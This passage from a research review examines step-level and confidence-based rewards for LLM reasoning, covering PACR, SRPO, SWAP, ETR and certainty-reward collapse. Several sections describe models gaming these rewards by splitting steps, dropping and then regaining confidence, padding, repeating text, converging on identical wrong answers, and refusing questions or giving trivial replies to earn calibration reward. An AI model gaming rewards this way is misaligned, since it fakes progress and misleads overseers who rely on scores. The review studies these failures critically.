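|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts everywhere | 100% | 5 | 29 |
| Scan, then 20 prefixes | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Scan, then 20 prefixes | 50% | 2.5 | 8 |
| Scan, then 20 prefixes | 20% | 1 | 20 |
| Four random windows | 11% | 0.56 | 36 |

With a recall of 50%, the scan still takes less than a third of the usual work for each pivotal step it finds. This works very well for someone building a training set, who can process more traces to make up for the missed steps. But an overseer checking one important trace would miss half of its pivotal steps and couldn't make up for them by checking other traces.

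Recall could well be low in practice, since confidence shifts often don't line up with pivotal steps, and single probes have located failing steps no better than a guess based on length. Any test of the procedure should compare it with two baselines that use the same number of rollouts, one at random positions and one at positions chosen by length. If the scan doesn't beat these baselines, any reduction in computation comes only from checking fewer steps.

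### Auditing unflagged steps

Measuring recall requires checking some of the unflagged steps, because the flagged steps only show how many alarms were false. The misses are also unlikely to be random, since a scan for shifts will tend to miss mistakes that the model makes with steady confidence. Few of these mistakes would appear in the training data of a PRM trained only on flagged steps.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged steps as well. Let π_i be the chance that step i gets checked, and let y_i be 1 if the check finds that it is pivotal and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of pivotal steps is

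T = Σ y_i / π_i, summed over the checked steps

Flagged steps are always selected (π_i = 1), so each pivotal one counts once. If unflagged steps have a 1% chance of selection, each pivotal one found counts 100 times, to account for the roughly 99 like it that nobody checked. The estimate is unbiased because step i adds y_i / π_i with probability π_i, which averages to y_i. This holds however inaccurate the scan is, as long as every step has some chance of selection.

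For example, suppose the scan flags 16 sentences in each of 1,000 traces, and rollouts find that 2,000 of these 16,000 sentences are pivotal. That leaves 128,000 unflagged sentences. A 1% audit checks 1,280 of them and finds 15 that are pivotal, so the scan missed an estimated 1,500. Its estimated recall is then 2,000 / 3,500, or 57%. The audit needs at most 2,560 more prefixes, an increase of 13%. Because the audit found only 15 pivotal sentences, the estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for recall from about 47% to 73%. For a single trace, a 1% audit would check only one or two sentences, which is too few for a useful estimate.

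Rollout errors matter much more here than for flagged steps. If rollouts wrongly identify 1% of ordinary steps as pivotal, an audit of 1,280 steps would produce about 13 false alarms, so nearly all of the 15 "missed" steps might be noise. The weighting doesn't correct for these errors, only for how the steps were chosen, so each apparent miss needs a second, independent set of rollouts before it counts.

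The chance of selecting a step for audit can vary, and it makes sense to raise it where the scan can't detect anything, such as in traces where confidence stays high throughout. If those steps have a 5% chance of selection, each gets a weight of 20, the inverse of that chance. The same weights can also make a PRM's training data representative again, although a single mislabelled step with a weight of 100 could then seriously distort the training.

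### Asking the model to find its own mistake

A simpler way to choose a step is to ask the model where its failed solution went wrong. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model its own wrong solution and a reference solution, and asked it to identify the first error and write a single replacement step. They tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 earlier attempts, with 32 rollouts from each starting point.

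| Rollouts start from | Correct | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| Just before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Just after the error | 0.07% | 29 |
| A replacement step written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| A replacement step written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Restarting just before the error was no better than starting over. The continuation value was almost zero both before and after the error, so the step wasn't pivotal for this model, even if it was wrong. On problems this hard, knowing where the mistake is doesn't help much unless the model also gets a better idea of what to do next, which came mostly from the reference solution.

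Yang and colleagues then trained the model on the correct beginnings of its solutions followed by the replacement steps, and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. The average score was 33.7, compared with 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone. But these averages include the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the averages were 34.9 and 32.0, a gain of about 3 points. The study didn't include a comparison with restarts at random steps, so we can't tell how much the choice of step contributed.

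*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares restarting a failed solution at the step the model identifies as its first error with restarting at a random step, which serves as the control. In the first method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model identifies the faulty step without seeing a reference solution. It then writes four new continuations from just before that step, along with four fresh solutions from the question. Training compares the continuations with one another and applies updates only to the text after the restart.

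SRPO scored highest on 7 of 10 reasoning benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter model and on 6 of 10 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Random restarts performed about the same overall as ordinary outcome-based training. On programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than either of those methods. These results are the best evidence here that the choice of step matters, because SRPO and random restarts differ only in where they restart.

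The advantage wasn't consistent, though. On olympiad problems, the kind used for training, SRPO scored slightly below random restarts for both models. Some of the gains on other problems also varied a lot between training runs. On physics questions, the larger model averaged 45.5% with SRPO, 39.8% with random restarts and 26.9% with ordinary training, but the two restart methods each had a standard deviation of about 12 points over three runs.

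The model also often chose the wrong step to restart from. On programming problems, about half of its choices were at or before the error that Claude Opus 4.5 identified. At least one of four continuations from those points was correct 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the model restarted after the error, leaving it in place. This suggests that restarting a little early is safer than restarting a little late, which is another reason to check the steps before a confidence shift.

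Samanta and colleagues also prove how much a perfect selector could reduce sampling. Let p be the chance that a randomly visited prefix has a clearly better next step. If a test that needs little compute can identify those prefixes, the number of compute-heavy samples needed falls by a factor of 1/p². With p = 0.1, random restarts would need 100 times as many of these samples. The proof assumes that the test is always correct and that the other prefixes offer little gain, so a real confidence scan would reduce sampling by less.

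SRPO works only on solutions known to be wrong, whereas a confidence scan can also run on a trace whose answer nobody has checked. A model could also state its confidence after each step of an unchecked trace, but *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tests whether stated confidence drops at the first error and concludes that models fail to monitor themselves while they reason. For solutions known to be wrong, the model's own choice and the largest confidence shifts could both flag steps for rollouts, and auditing both on the same solutions would show which misses more.

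## Does rewarding steps that raise confidence in the correct answer improve reasoning?

Rewarding steps that raise confidence in the correct answer probably improves reasoning a little. In published tests, it has raised average scores by up to three points compared with training on final answers alone. But nearly all the models tested are from the Qwen family, and some of the largest gains amount to solving a few more problems. With some versions of the reward, a model can also collect more reward without getting any closer to the answer.

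### How PACR works

*PACR*, from October 2025, is the most direct version of this idea. A month earlier, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* also rewarded steps for the information they added about the correct answer, to stop models from telling users what they want to hear.

Here c_t is again the log-probability of the reference answer under forced answering, and the gain from a step is the confidence shift

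g_t = c_t − c_(t−1)

The method comes in two forms, and both start from eight attempts at each question. The sparse form gives each attempt a single reward:

0.9 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × (share of steps with g_t > 0)

Training then compares this reward with the average for the eight attempts. The dense form gives each step its own credit. It adds the step's gain to the gains that follow, using a discount factor γ to give later ones less weight:

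G_t = g_t + γ · g_(t+1) + γ² · g_(t+2) + …

At each step number, it rescales the eight values of G_t so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The step's advantage is 0.9 times the usual advantage for the final answer plus 0.1 times this rescaled value. Because the rescaled value is never negative, the confidence term can raise a step's advantage but never lower it. The team also tried subtracting the average of the other attempts, which penalises steps with below-average returns. With this change, accuracy rose faster at first but levelled off lower.

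With these weights, the confidence term usually has little effect. If four of the eight attempts are correct, the final-answer term is +0.45 for the correct ones and −0.45 for the others, and the confidence term adds at most 0.1. But if all eight fail, the final-answer term is zero for every attempt, and only the confidence term is left. A step reward could help most on these questions, because the model learns nothing from them in ordinary training. But if the confidence term rewards a bad step, the final-answer term can't offset it.

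### What the proof covers

The paper includes a proof that good steps raise confidence in the correct answer on average. By Bayes' rule, the gain from a step equals

g_t = log( P(step | question, earlier steps, correct answer) / P(step | question, earlier steps) )

So a step has a positive gain if the model would be more likely to write it when told the answer. If the model is told the answer and then samples its next step, the average gain is the KL divergence between the distribution of steps with the answer known and the distribution without it, which can't be negative.

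In training, however, the model writes its steps without being given the answer. By the same algebra, the average gain is then minus a KL divergence, which is zero or negative. For example, suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.5. A good next step would raise it to 0.9, a bad one would lower it to 0.1, and the model is equally likely to write either. If it were given the answer, it would write the good step 90% of the time, for an average gain of +0.37. Without the answer, it writes each step half the time, and the average gain is −0.51. The probability stays at 0.5 on average, but on a logarithmic scale the fall to 0.1 is much larger than the rise to 0.9.

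The reward can still be useful when its average is negative, because training depends mainly on which steps did better than others. But a negative average means the proof gives no reason to expect confidence to rise steadily in traces the model generates itself.

The proof also assumes that the model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule, but the probabilities from forced answers don't. Under that rule, the probability of the answer after a prefix is an average over everything the model might write next, so it is close to the continuation value. *PACR* instead measures the probability of the answer if the model stops reasoning and answers immediately, which can be much lower, as in the earlier long multiplication example.

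A step can raise confidence in the correct answer without being valid. If a model already has the answer 6, it might write "the answer is clearly 6", which would produce a large gain in confidence. The paper assumes that a capable model will write sound reasoning when it has the answer, but the model could also write a plausible justification after the fact.

### Test scores

The team trained three models on competition mathematics and tested them on five benchmarks. The baseline was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, the group comparison method DeepSeek used. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The last two columns show where the dense form's improvement came from.

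| Model | Dr. GRPO | Sparse form | Dense form | Dense gain on AIME 2024 | Dense gain on the other four tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 | +10.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 | +13.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 | +6.7 | +2.1 |

AIME 2024 accounts for about nine-tenths of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement. The gain on that test was 13.3 points, or four of its 30 problems. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points. Both models attempted the same problems, which reduces the error somewhat, but a gain of four problems could still easily be luck.

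The team says it averaged all results over three training runs. But all nine AIME scores for the models it trained correspond to whole numbers of problems solved, which would be unlikely if they were averages of three runs. The scores may therefore come from single runs, which would make them noisier than the team's description suggests.

The results for Qwen3-4B are better evidence. Its score on OlympiadBench, a much larger set of hard problems, rose by 8.2 points with the dense form and 7.6 with the sparse form. Gains of that size in both forms are harder to attribute to chance. However, its score on MATH-500 fell by 1.6 points with the dense form and 2.2 with the sparse form, so the improvement wasn't general.

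### Do large gains mark the steps that matter?

*PACR* tested whether larger gains in confidence mark more important steps by asking GPT-5 to compare pairs of steps from correct traces and pick the one that contributed more to the answer. GPT-5 chose the step with the larger gain significantly more often than chance.

This is a judge's opinion about a finished trace, and nobody removed or resampled a step to check it. GPT-5's instructions were also to prefer a step that adds "a decisive constraint, calculation, elimination, or conclusion". Forced answers tend to shift at calculations and conclusions anyway, so the test favours agreement between the judge and the confidence measure. It could miss cases like the paper's currency problem, where the model planned the whole solution at step 4 (two conversions, then a subtraction), but the large gain of 5.81 came at step 7, when it carried out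 the first conversion. The paper describes both steps as pivotal and the calculation as the more significant, but rollouts might well have ranked the planning step higher.

The team also found that confidence in the correct answer rose at a larger share of steps in correct traces than in wrong ones. This is partly expected, because a correct trace has to end with the model favouring the correct answer. Among correct traces, the share was also higher in those GPT-5 judged logically coherent than in those it judged spurious.

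In a later paper, *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each step in 570 correct traces by how far it raised confidence in the correct answer above its previous high. They then used rollouts, deleting a late step and having the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points when they deleted a high-scoring step, 5.5 points when they deleted a random step and 1.3 points when they deleted a low-scoring one. The steps were similar in length and position, so neither explains the difference.

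They also ran 16 rollouts from just before and just after each step. Where the chance of success had been below 25%, high-scoring steps raised it by 29 percentage points and low-scoring steps by 14. Where it had been between 50% and 75%, high-scoring steps raised it by 19 points and low-scoring steps didn't raise it at all. Every trace in the sample ended in a correct answer, which biases all these figures upwards but doesn't obviously explain the gap between high- and low-scoring steps.

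This is good evidence that gains in confidence help identify which steps matter. It fits less well with Bogdan and colleagues' finding that forced answers lag behind plans, perhaps because Li and colleagues' steps were about 350 tokens long, enough to contain both a plan and its calculation. The results are also averages, so they don't show how many important steps had low scores.

Those probably include steps that only become useful later. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that collect evidence from long documents. When two passages are useful only together, the first one collected earns almost nothing. The method therefore adds credit after the attempt ends by removing each passage in turn and measuring how much worse the model predicts the answer without it. Both passages then get credit. But if two passages contain the same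 fact, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any of this added credit.

### What the gains add up to

If the gains aren't discounted, everything between the first and last readings cancels:

g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T = (c_1 − c_0) + (c_2 − c_1) + … + (c_T − c_(T−1)) = c_T − c_0

The starting confidence c_0 is the same for every attempt at a question, so ranking attempts by their total gain is the same as ranking them by their final confidence in the correct answer. This total is hard to inflate with extra steps and detours, because they affect it only if they change the final confidence. But it is an outcome reward, and it contains no information about which step was responsible for the gain.

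To reward the intermediate steps as well as the end result, a method has to prevent this cancellation, which can let a model collect extra reward without reasoning better. The table compares four invented traces. In each, the log-probability of the correct answer starts at −3.0 and drops slightly at the first step.

| Trace | Readings | Sum of gains | Share of steps that rise | Sum of rises, ignoring falls | Sum of new highs |
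|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large gain | −3.0, −3.1, −1.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| The same gain in three parts | −3.0, −3.1, −2.4, −1.7, −1.0 | 2.0 | 75% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| A fall and a recovery | −3.0, −3.1, −1.0, −3.0, −1.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| A gain that is later lost | −3.0, −3.1, −1.0, −3.0 | 0.0 | 33% | 2.1 | 2.0 |

*PACR*'s sparse form uses the share of steps where confidence rises. A model can increase this share by spreading one insight over several small steps, since a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. If a method adds up the rises and ignores the falls, the model can get a larger reward when its confidence drops and then recovers. In the third trace, this nearly doubles the reward, although the trace ends at the same confidence as the first.

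The dense form does count falls, but discounting means it can still reward progress that doesn't last. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a step raises the log-probability by 2, but the model loses the whole gain ten steps later. The fall counts for only 0.9¹⁰ × 2, or 0.70, so the early step keeps a net credit of 1.30. The rewards don't rule out these tricks, though a model won't necessarily learn them, and the weight of 0.1 limits how much reward they could bring.

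There is a standard way to add intermediate rewards without creating such openings. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that if Φ(s) is any fixed score for a situation s, adding the reward

γ · Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

leaves the best strategy unchanged. The method is called potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. It works because the additions cancel along every path, even with discounting. In tasks that end, the potential also has to be the same at every ending, or the model is paid for finishing in one place and not another.

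*PACR*'s gains resemble potential-based shaping, with confidence in the correct answer as the potential, but they don't meet the theorem's conditions. The dense form discounts the gains but doesn't multiply the new confidence by γ, so the terms don't fully cancel. Final confidence also differs between traces, so the gains change what the model is rewarded for, though a model that ends up confident in the correct answer usually gives it. The potential also depends on the model being trained. As the model changes, the same trace can earn a different reward, and confidence after the same prefix can rise without the model writing better steps. The theorem explains why it matters to count falls in confidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward is safe.

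### Paying only for new highs

Two methods from early 2026 pay for a step only if it takes confidence in the correct answer above every earlier reading in the trace:

reward for step t = max( 0, c_t − highest earlier reading )

*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this Marginal Information Gain and introduces it to prevent "pump-and-dump" behaviour, in which a model lowers its confidence to be rewarded for raising it again. The rule prevents this because the total reward equals the highest confidence reading minus the first, so regaining lost confidence adds nothing. However, the fourth trace in the table still gets the full 2.0. A model that finds the correct answer and then abandons it would get the same reward as one that keeps it.

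The paper tested several ways of combining confidence readings on 84 grade-school problems, comparing each result with the success rate of 32 rollouts. Summing new highs gave a rank correlation of 0.671 and the plain sum of gains gave 0.670, which suggests that confidence usually peaked at or near the end. Final confidence alone did better, at 0.827. Counting rises in full but capping the penalty for each fall did worst, at 0.411. Limiting the penalty for falls seems to make the reward less accurate even before a model has been trained to exploit it.

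Marginal Information Gain calculates rewards for individual steps, but its training objective adds them up for each attempt and gives every reasoning token the same advantage. In effect, it rewards the whole trace for the model's peak confidence in the correct answer. The full method also trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions, which makes the results harder to interpret. On AIME 2025, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.3% with the full method but zero without the imitation. The confidence reward does seem to have helped on MATH. Without the imitation, accuracy was 79.1% on the easiest level and 35.1% on the hardest, compared with 74.4% and 33.6% for ordinary GRPO. However, the untrained model scored 81.4% on the easiest level.

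The method of Li and colleagues, SWAP, does give steps different amounts of credit, and its main purpose is to shorten traces. If a solution is longer than the median correct solution to the same question, it incurs a penalty in proportion to the excess. SWAP divides the penalty among the steps with weights

w_t = exp(−g_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(−g_j / τ)

where τ controls how unequal the shares are. Steps that added little confidence in the correct answer bear most of the penalty. Each step also earns its payment for reaching a new high, and each token gets credit for the steps that end after it. This credit applies only if the final answer is correct, so a model can't profit from finding the answer and then abandoning it.

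For a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, SWAP cut the average length by 56% and raised average accuracy across six benchmarks from 42.3% to 46.5%. Other versions of the reward show which parts mattered:

| Rewards used | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| Steps only | 40.9 | 5,205 |
| Final answer, with a length penalty on the whole trace | 42.6 | 5,146 |
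| Final answer and steps, no length penalty | 45.7 | 6,613 |
| Final answer and steps, penalty spread evenly | 46.3 | 5,499 |
| Final answer and steps, penalty weighted by gain (SWAP) | 46.5 | 4,367 |

The step reward lowered accuracy when used alone, so it can't replace a check on the final answer. Weighting the length penalty by gain barely changed accuracy but saved another 21% of the tokens. The comparison doesn't include a run that rewards the final answer without a length penalty, so it can't show how much accuracy the step reward added.

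The experiment with Qwen3-14B, the largest model Li and colleagues tested, does include ordinary GRPO. SWAP scored 77.6% to GRPO's 77.4% and used 38% fewer tokens, so the confidence reward made reasoning shorter but hardly more accurate. Step size also affected accuracy. Scoring each sentence separately reduced the small model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.5% to 79.3%.

### Rewarding falls in uncertainty

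*ETR* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the fall in next-token entropy from one step to the next. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so the entropy term needs no reference answer, though the method applies it only to correct solutions.

The team points out that a plain sum of these falls cancels to the first entropy minus the last. To reward the route, they add momentum. If Δ_t is the fall in entropy at step t, the running trend is

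S_t = 0.9 · S_(t−1) + Δ_t

and the entropy reward is the sum of S_t over all steps. A fall near the beginning of a long trace then counts almost ten times as much as one at the last step, because it keeps contributing to later values of S_t.

This makes the reward easier to exploit. Suppose that in a 30-step trace, entropy falls by 1 at step 2, stays flat, and then rises by 1 at the last step. Entropy ends where it began, but the reward is about 8.5. The model can also increase its reward by padding the trace. If entropy falls by 1 at step 2 and then stays flat, the reward is 1 if the trace ends there and 6.1 if it continues to step 10. In practice the traces became much shorter, so the model evidently didn't learn to pad.

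For a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 68.0%, while average trace length fell by 67%. Traces stayed long without momentum, and average accuracy fell to about 49% without the reward for correct answers.

Much of the accuracy gain may come from the model finishing within the token limit, which is useful but isn't better reasoning. The original model scored 24.2% on GPQA, no better than guessing among four options, and its traces averaged 11,300 tokens with a limit of 16,384. When Li and colleagues tested the same model with twice that limit and a different sampling method, it scored 48.0%, well above the 37.3% it reached after the entropy training.

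### When every attempt fails

*PACR* relies entirely on confidence when every attempt at a question is wrong. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a reward for this case. They give the model the question and the correct answer, have it write several reference solutions, and keep the one that makes the correct answer most likely. This is close to what *PACR*'s proof assumes, since the model writes these steps after being given the answer.

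They then score each prefix of a failed attempt by how much it helps the model continue into the reference solution:

score = largest value, over endings of the reference, of log P(ending | question, prefix) − log P(ending | question, masked prefix)

The second term hides the content of the prefix, which removes credit for endings that would be likely anyway. *IG-Search* (2026) uses a similar comparison for models that search for information. It rewards a search by how much more likely the correct answer is with the retrieved text than with randomly chosen text.

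In one failed attempt at a reading question, a step that picked out the right facts scored 0.87, while a step that used the wrong dates in another attempt scored 0.12. On DROP, a reading comprehension test that involves arithmetic and sorting, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70.7% with the reward for steps that raise confidence in the correct answer and 68.4% without it. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% with the full method and 74.4% with the baseline. All these results come from a single random seed.

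Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the reference solution. When the team chose a reference at random instead of selecting the best one, accuracy fell to 66.2%, lower than with no step reward. The reward is also likely to undervalue a sound attempt that solves the problem differently from the reference, because its steps wouldn't lead naturally into the reference's next lines.

### Beyond Qwen models

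All the models trained in these experiments are Qwen models or, in the case of the distilled DeepSeek models, were built from Qwen models. Other researchers have raised Qwen models' mathematics scores with rewards that carried no information about correctness, including random rewards. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that a reward improved the model's reasoning.

Comparing each method with ordinary reinforcement learning partly addresses this problem, because both versions start from the same model. But adding a step reward also changes how strongly training pushes each token's probability up or down, whatever the reward measures. *PACR*'s dense form, for instance, adds a positive amount to most steps. A good control, which *PACR* doesn't include, would be to shuffle the gains among the steps of each trace and train again. If scores rose just as much, the improvement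 wouldn't depend on which steps had raised confidence in the correct answer.

The one training result from another family uses a different signal. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. Its method, SHEAR, divides each attempt into overlapping spans of 100 tokens. For each span, it finds the most similar span among the attempts with the opposite result, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. It then multiplies each token's usual advantage by the largest distance among the spans that contain it. This increases the penalty for tokens in incorrect attempts and the reward for tokens in correct ones where the activations are unlike any in the attempts with the opposite result.

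In tests with 16 rollouts per prefix, the distance tended to rise as the chance of success fell. When both were averaged by position in the trace, their correlation was −0.96, but any two quantities that change steadily along a trace would correlate strongly. The correlation between changes in distance and changes in success within individual traces is more informative. It was −0.42, though the team included changes as small as one rollout in 16, many of which must be noise.

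| Model | GRPO | SHEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 26.2 |

These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and three training runs. Encouragingly, the gain for Llama, a Meta model, is about the same size as the gains for the Qwen models. But Llama's gain came from the AIME and AMC competitions, and its scores on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench fell by 1.4 and 1.7 points. The team tested each run every five training steps and kept its best average on the same benchmarks, which inflates all the scores and favors methods whose scores fluctuate more.

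Another of the team's experiments, which replaced the Wasserstein distance with the angle between average activations, comes closer to the missing control. Accuracy was 48.4%, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 48.8%. The difference is small, but it suggests that giving tokens unequal weights doesn't help by itself. SHEAR doesn't measure confidence, however, so its Llama result doesn't show whether rewarding gains in confidence in the correct answer would work outside the Qwen family.

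## How do models exploit rewards for confidence or for individual steps?

If the only reward is a model's own certainty, training usually helps for a while and then makes the model sure of wrong answers. A model rewarded for individual steps can often raise its reward by splitting or merging them, without reasoning any better.

Training on either kind of reward can have three outcomes. The model can game the score, which is the reward hacking that DeepSeek's team wanted to avoid. The score can stop tracking correctness, for example when confidence rises as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Or the score can stay accurate while the model improves. The reward can rise in all three cases, so telling them apart requires an independent check of the answers.

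### Sharpening what the model already prefers

*PACR* measures the model's confidence in a known correct answer. Other methods work without an answer key by rewarding the model for being certain of its own output or for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards sharpen the preferences the model already has. This helps when the model's initial preference is right, but otherwise entrenches the error.

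The mechanism is easiest to see with majority voting, where an attempt earns 1 if its answer is the most common one among the model's attempts and 0 otherwise. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the earlier model. If a round of training ran all the way to its optimum, the probability p of the majority answer would become

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

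The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β) each round. For example, with β = 1, a model that starts out giving one answer 40% of the time and a second answer 35% of the time will, after three rounds, give the first 93% of the time and the second 4%. The model earns the same reward whether the first answer is correct and accuracy rises from 40% to 93%, or the second is correct and accuracy falls from 35% to 4%.

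He et al. prove that p converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes that answer more likely. Real training takes one small step per round, so p approaches 1 more slowly than it does in the formula.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, with a reward for low uncertainty. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct.

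Surprisingly, training on a problem the model gets wrong can help it solve other problems. The team trained separately on six such problems, and each time the model learned to solve the same two others. But those two had also changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so they were already known to respond well to sharpening.

### Early gains, then collapse

On a larger scale, He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 competition problems. At first, training on majority votes worked at least as well as training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning four settings for five different rewards mostly changed when the decline began. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

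The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which strongly favours short answers. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a hundred-token response scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very little. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. With self-certainty and majority voting as rewards, performance declined more slowly and without such an obvious exploit.

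Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, also report runs on two small models in which self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH fell to zero. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, Rahman and colleagues found that training collapsed after about 150 steps whether the reward was self-certainty or majority voting. With majority voting, the model had learned to give identical wrong answers.

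*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) studies a model that states its confidence before it answers. A first training stage rewarded correct answers, and a second rewarded only the stated confidence. During the second stage, the model began to refuse questions or give trivial replies, such as a stated confidence of 0.003 followed by a request for more context. Such a reply earns a nearly perfect calibration reward, because the model correctly predicted that it would not give a right answer. The paper's remedy is to train confidence and correctness together.

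### Certainty rewards for code

Jin and colleagues tested four certainty rewards on 6,753 programming problems, using a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed test cases. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
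| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Low next-token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Log-probability of the tokens written | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |

GRPO reached 15.4% at about step 100 and showed no collapse. By then, according to the paper's main text, the certainty rewards had shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. The appendix instead describes default runs in which three of the four rewards pushed responses towards the maximum length. In both accounts, the models lost much of their reasoning.

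Self-certainty scores also rose for both right and wrong solutions in the model trained on them, and they separated the two less well than in the model trained with GRPO. This is the second outcome, where the score loses its link to correctness.

Jin and colleagues tried switching the reward from self-certainty to test cases partway through training. A model that switched at step 50 reached 15.1% after 40 steps of GRPO, about the same as using GRPO from the start. One that switched at step 105 reached only 12.0%. But a model rewarded for low entropy for 105 steps recovered to 14.8%, so the damage isn't always lasting. Switching early didn't improve the final result, but it could reduce the number of test cases needed.

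A penalty for moving away from the starting model slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. Accuracy in the self-certainty run was 13.0% at step 80 with the penalty and 9.3% at step 200 without it. The penalty's benefit is smaller than this difference, because the run without it had 120 more steps to deteriorate.

Lu and colleagues keep the certainty reward but make it harder to earn. They rank the tokens in each response from most to least certain and average the self-certainty in several windows along this ranking. One response beats another only if its averages are higher in enough of the windows, and a response earns the reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible attempts. A few extremely certain tokens are therefore not enough to earn the reward.

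At the end of training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.2% on 12 benchmarks with this method. The best checkpoint trained on plain self-certainty averaged 34.5%, and the best one trained on true answers averaged 36.1%. For a Llama model, the method scored 26.2%, compared with 24.9% for self-certainty and 27.6% for true answers. These are good results for a method that doesn't use an answer key. But it still rewards a model for being more certain than it was in its other attempts, so longer training could well entrench errors too.

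### Conditions for success

Certainty rewards seem to work best when the model is already reliable on the kind of problem it trains on. Jin and colleagues found one exception to the failures on code. On Qwen3-4B, self-certainty scored 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for GRPO, and the advantage lasted until training ended at step 105. On a newer version of the test, the two methods were about equal, and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME.

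The team attributes this to the model's greater capacity. But a 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 17.1% with the best certainty reward and 22.1% with GRPO, so size can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-4B was much better at mathematics than the other models, scoring above 60% on AIME 2024. That fits He and colleagues' account, in which sharpening helps a model whose most likely answer is usually right. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% with a *random* reward in a run with a longer token limit, and 14.5% with the best certainty reward.

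*No Free Lunch* (2025), an earlier study of these internal rewards, found that they helped base models at the start of training but did little for models that had already been through instruction tuning.

Whether training collapses also depends on the amount of data. In He and colleagues' tests, training with majority voting on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Accuracy on other competition problems improved even when the majority answers to nearly all of the 32 training problems were wrong. The team suggests that small datasets change the model only locally. Training may also stay stable for a simpler reason. Once every attempt at a problem gives the same answer, every advantage is zero and training on that problem stops, which happens quickly with 32 problems.

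This makes the rewards more promising for adapting a model to a small set of test problems than for general training, but they can fail even there. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the decline was slower, but accuracy still fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty as the reward.

### Predicting the collapse

He and colleagues propose an indicator called the Model Collapse Step. They train a model with majority voting and record the step at which "reward accuracy", the share of rewards that agree with the true answers, falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that reached this step later gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Testing all seven this way took 1.19 billion tokens, while full training runs took 6.66 billion.

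The paper says this indicator needs no true answers, but reward accuracy can't be calculated without them. The seven values fall into two groups, from 14 to 22 steps and from 112 to 195, so the evidence is strongest for telling poor candidates from good ones. Because the indicator comes from a run that has already collapsed, it helps someone choose a model to train but gives no warning during training.

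Entropy alone isn't a reliable warning of collapse either. He et al. found that base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner.

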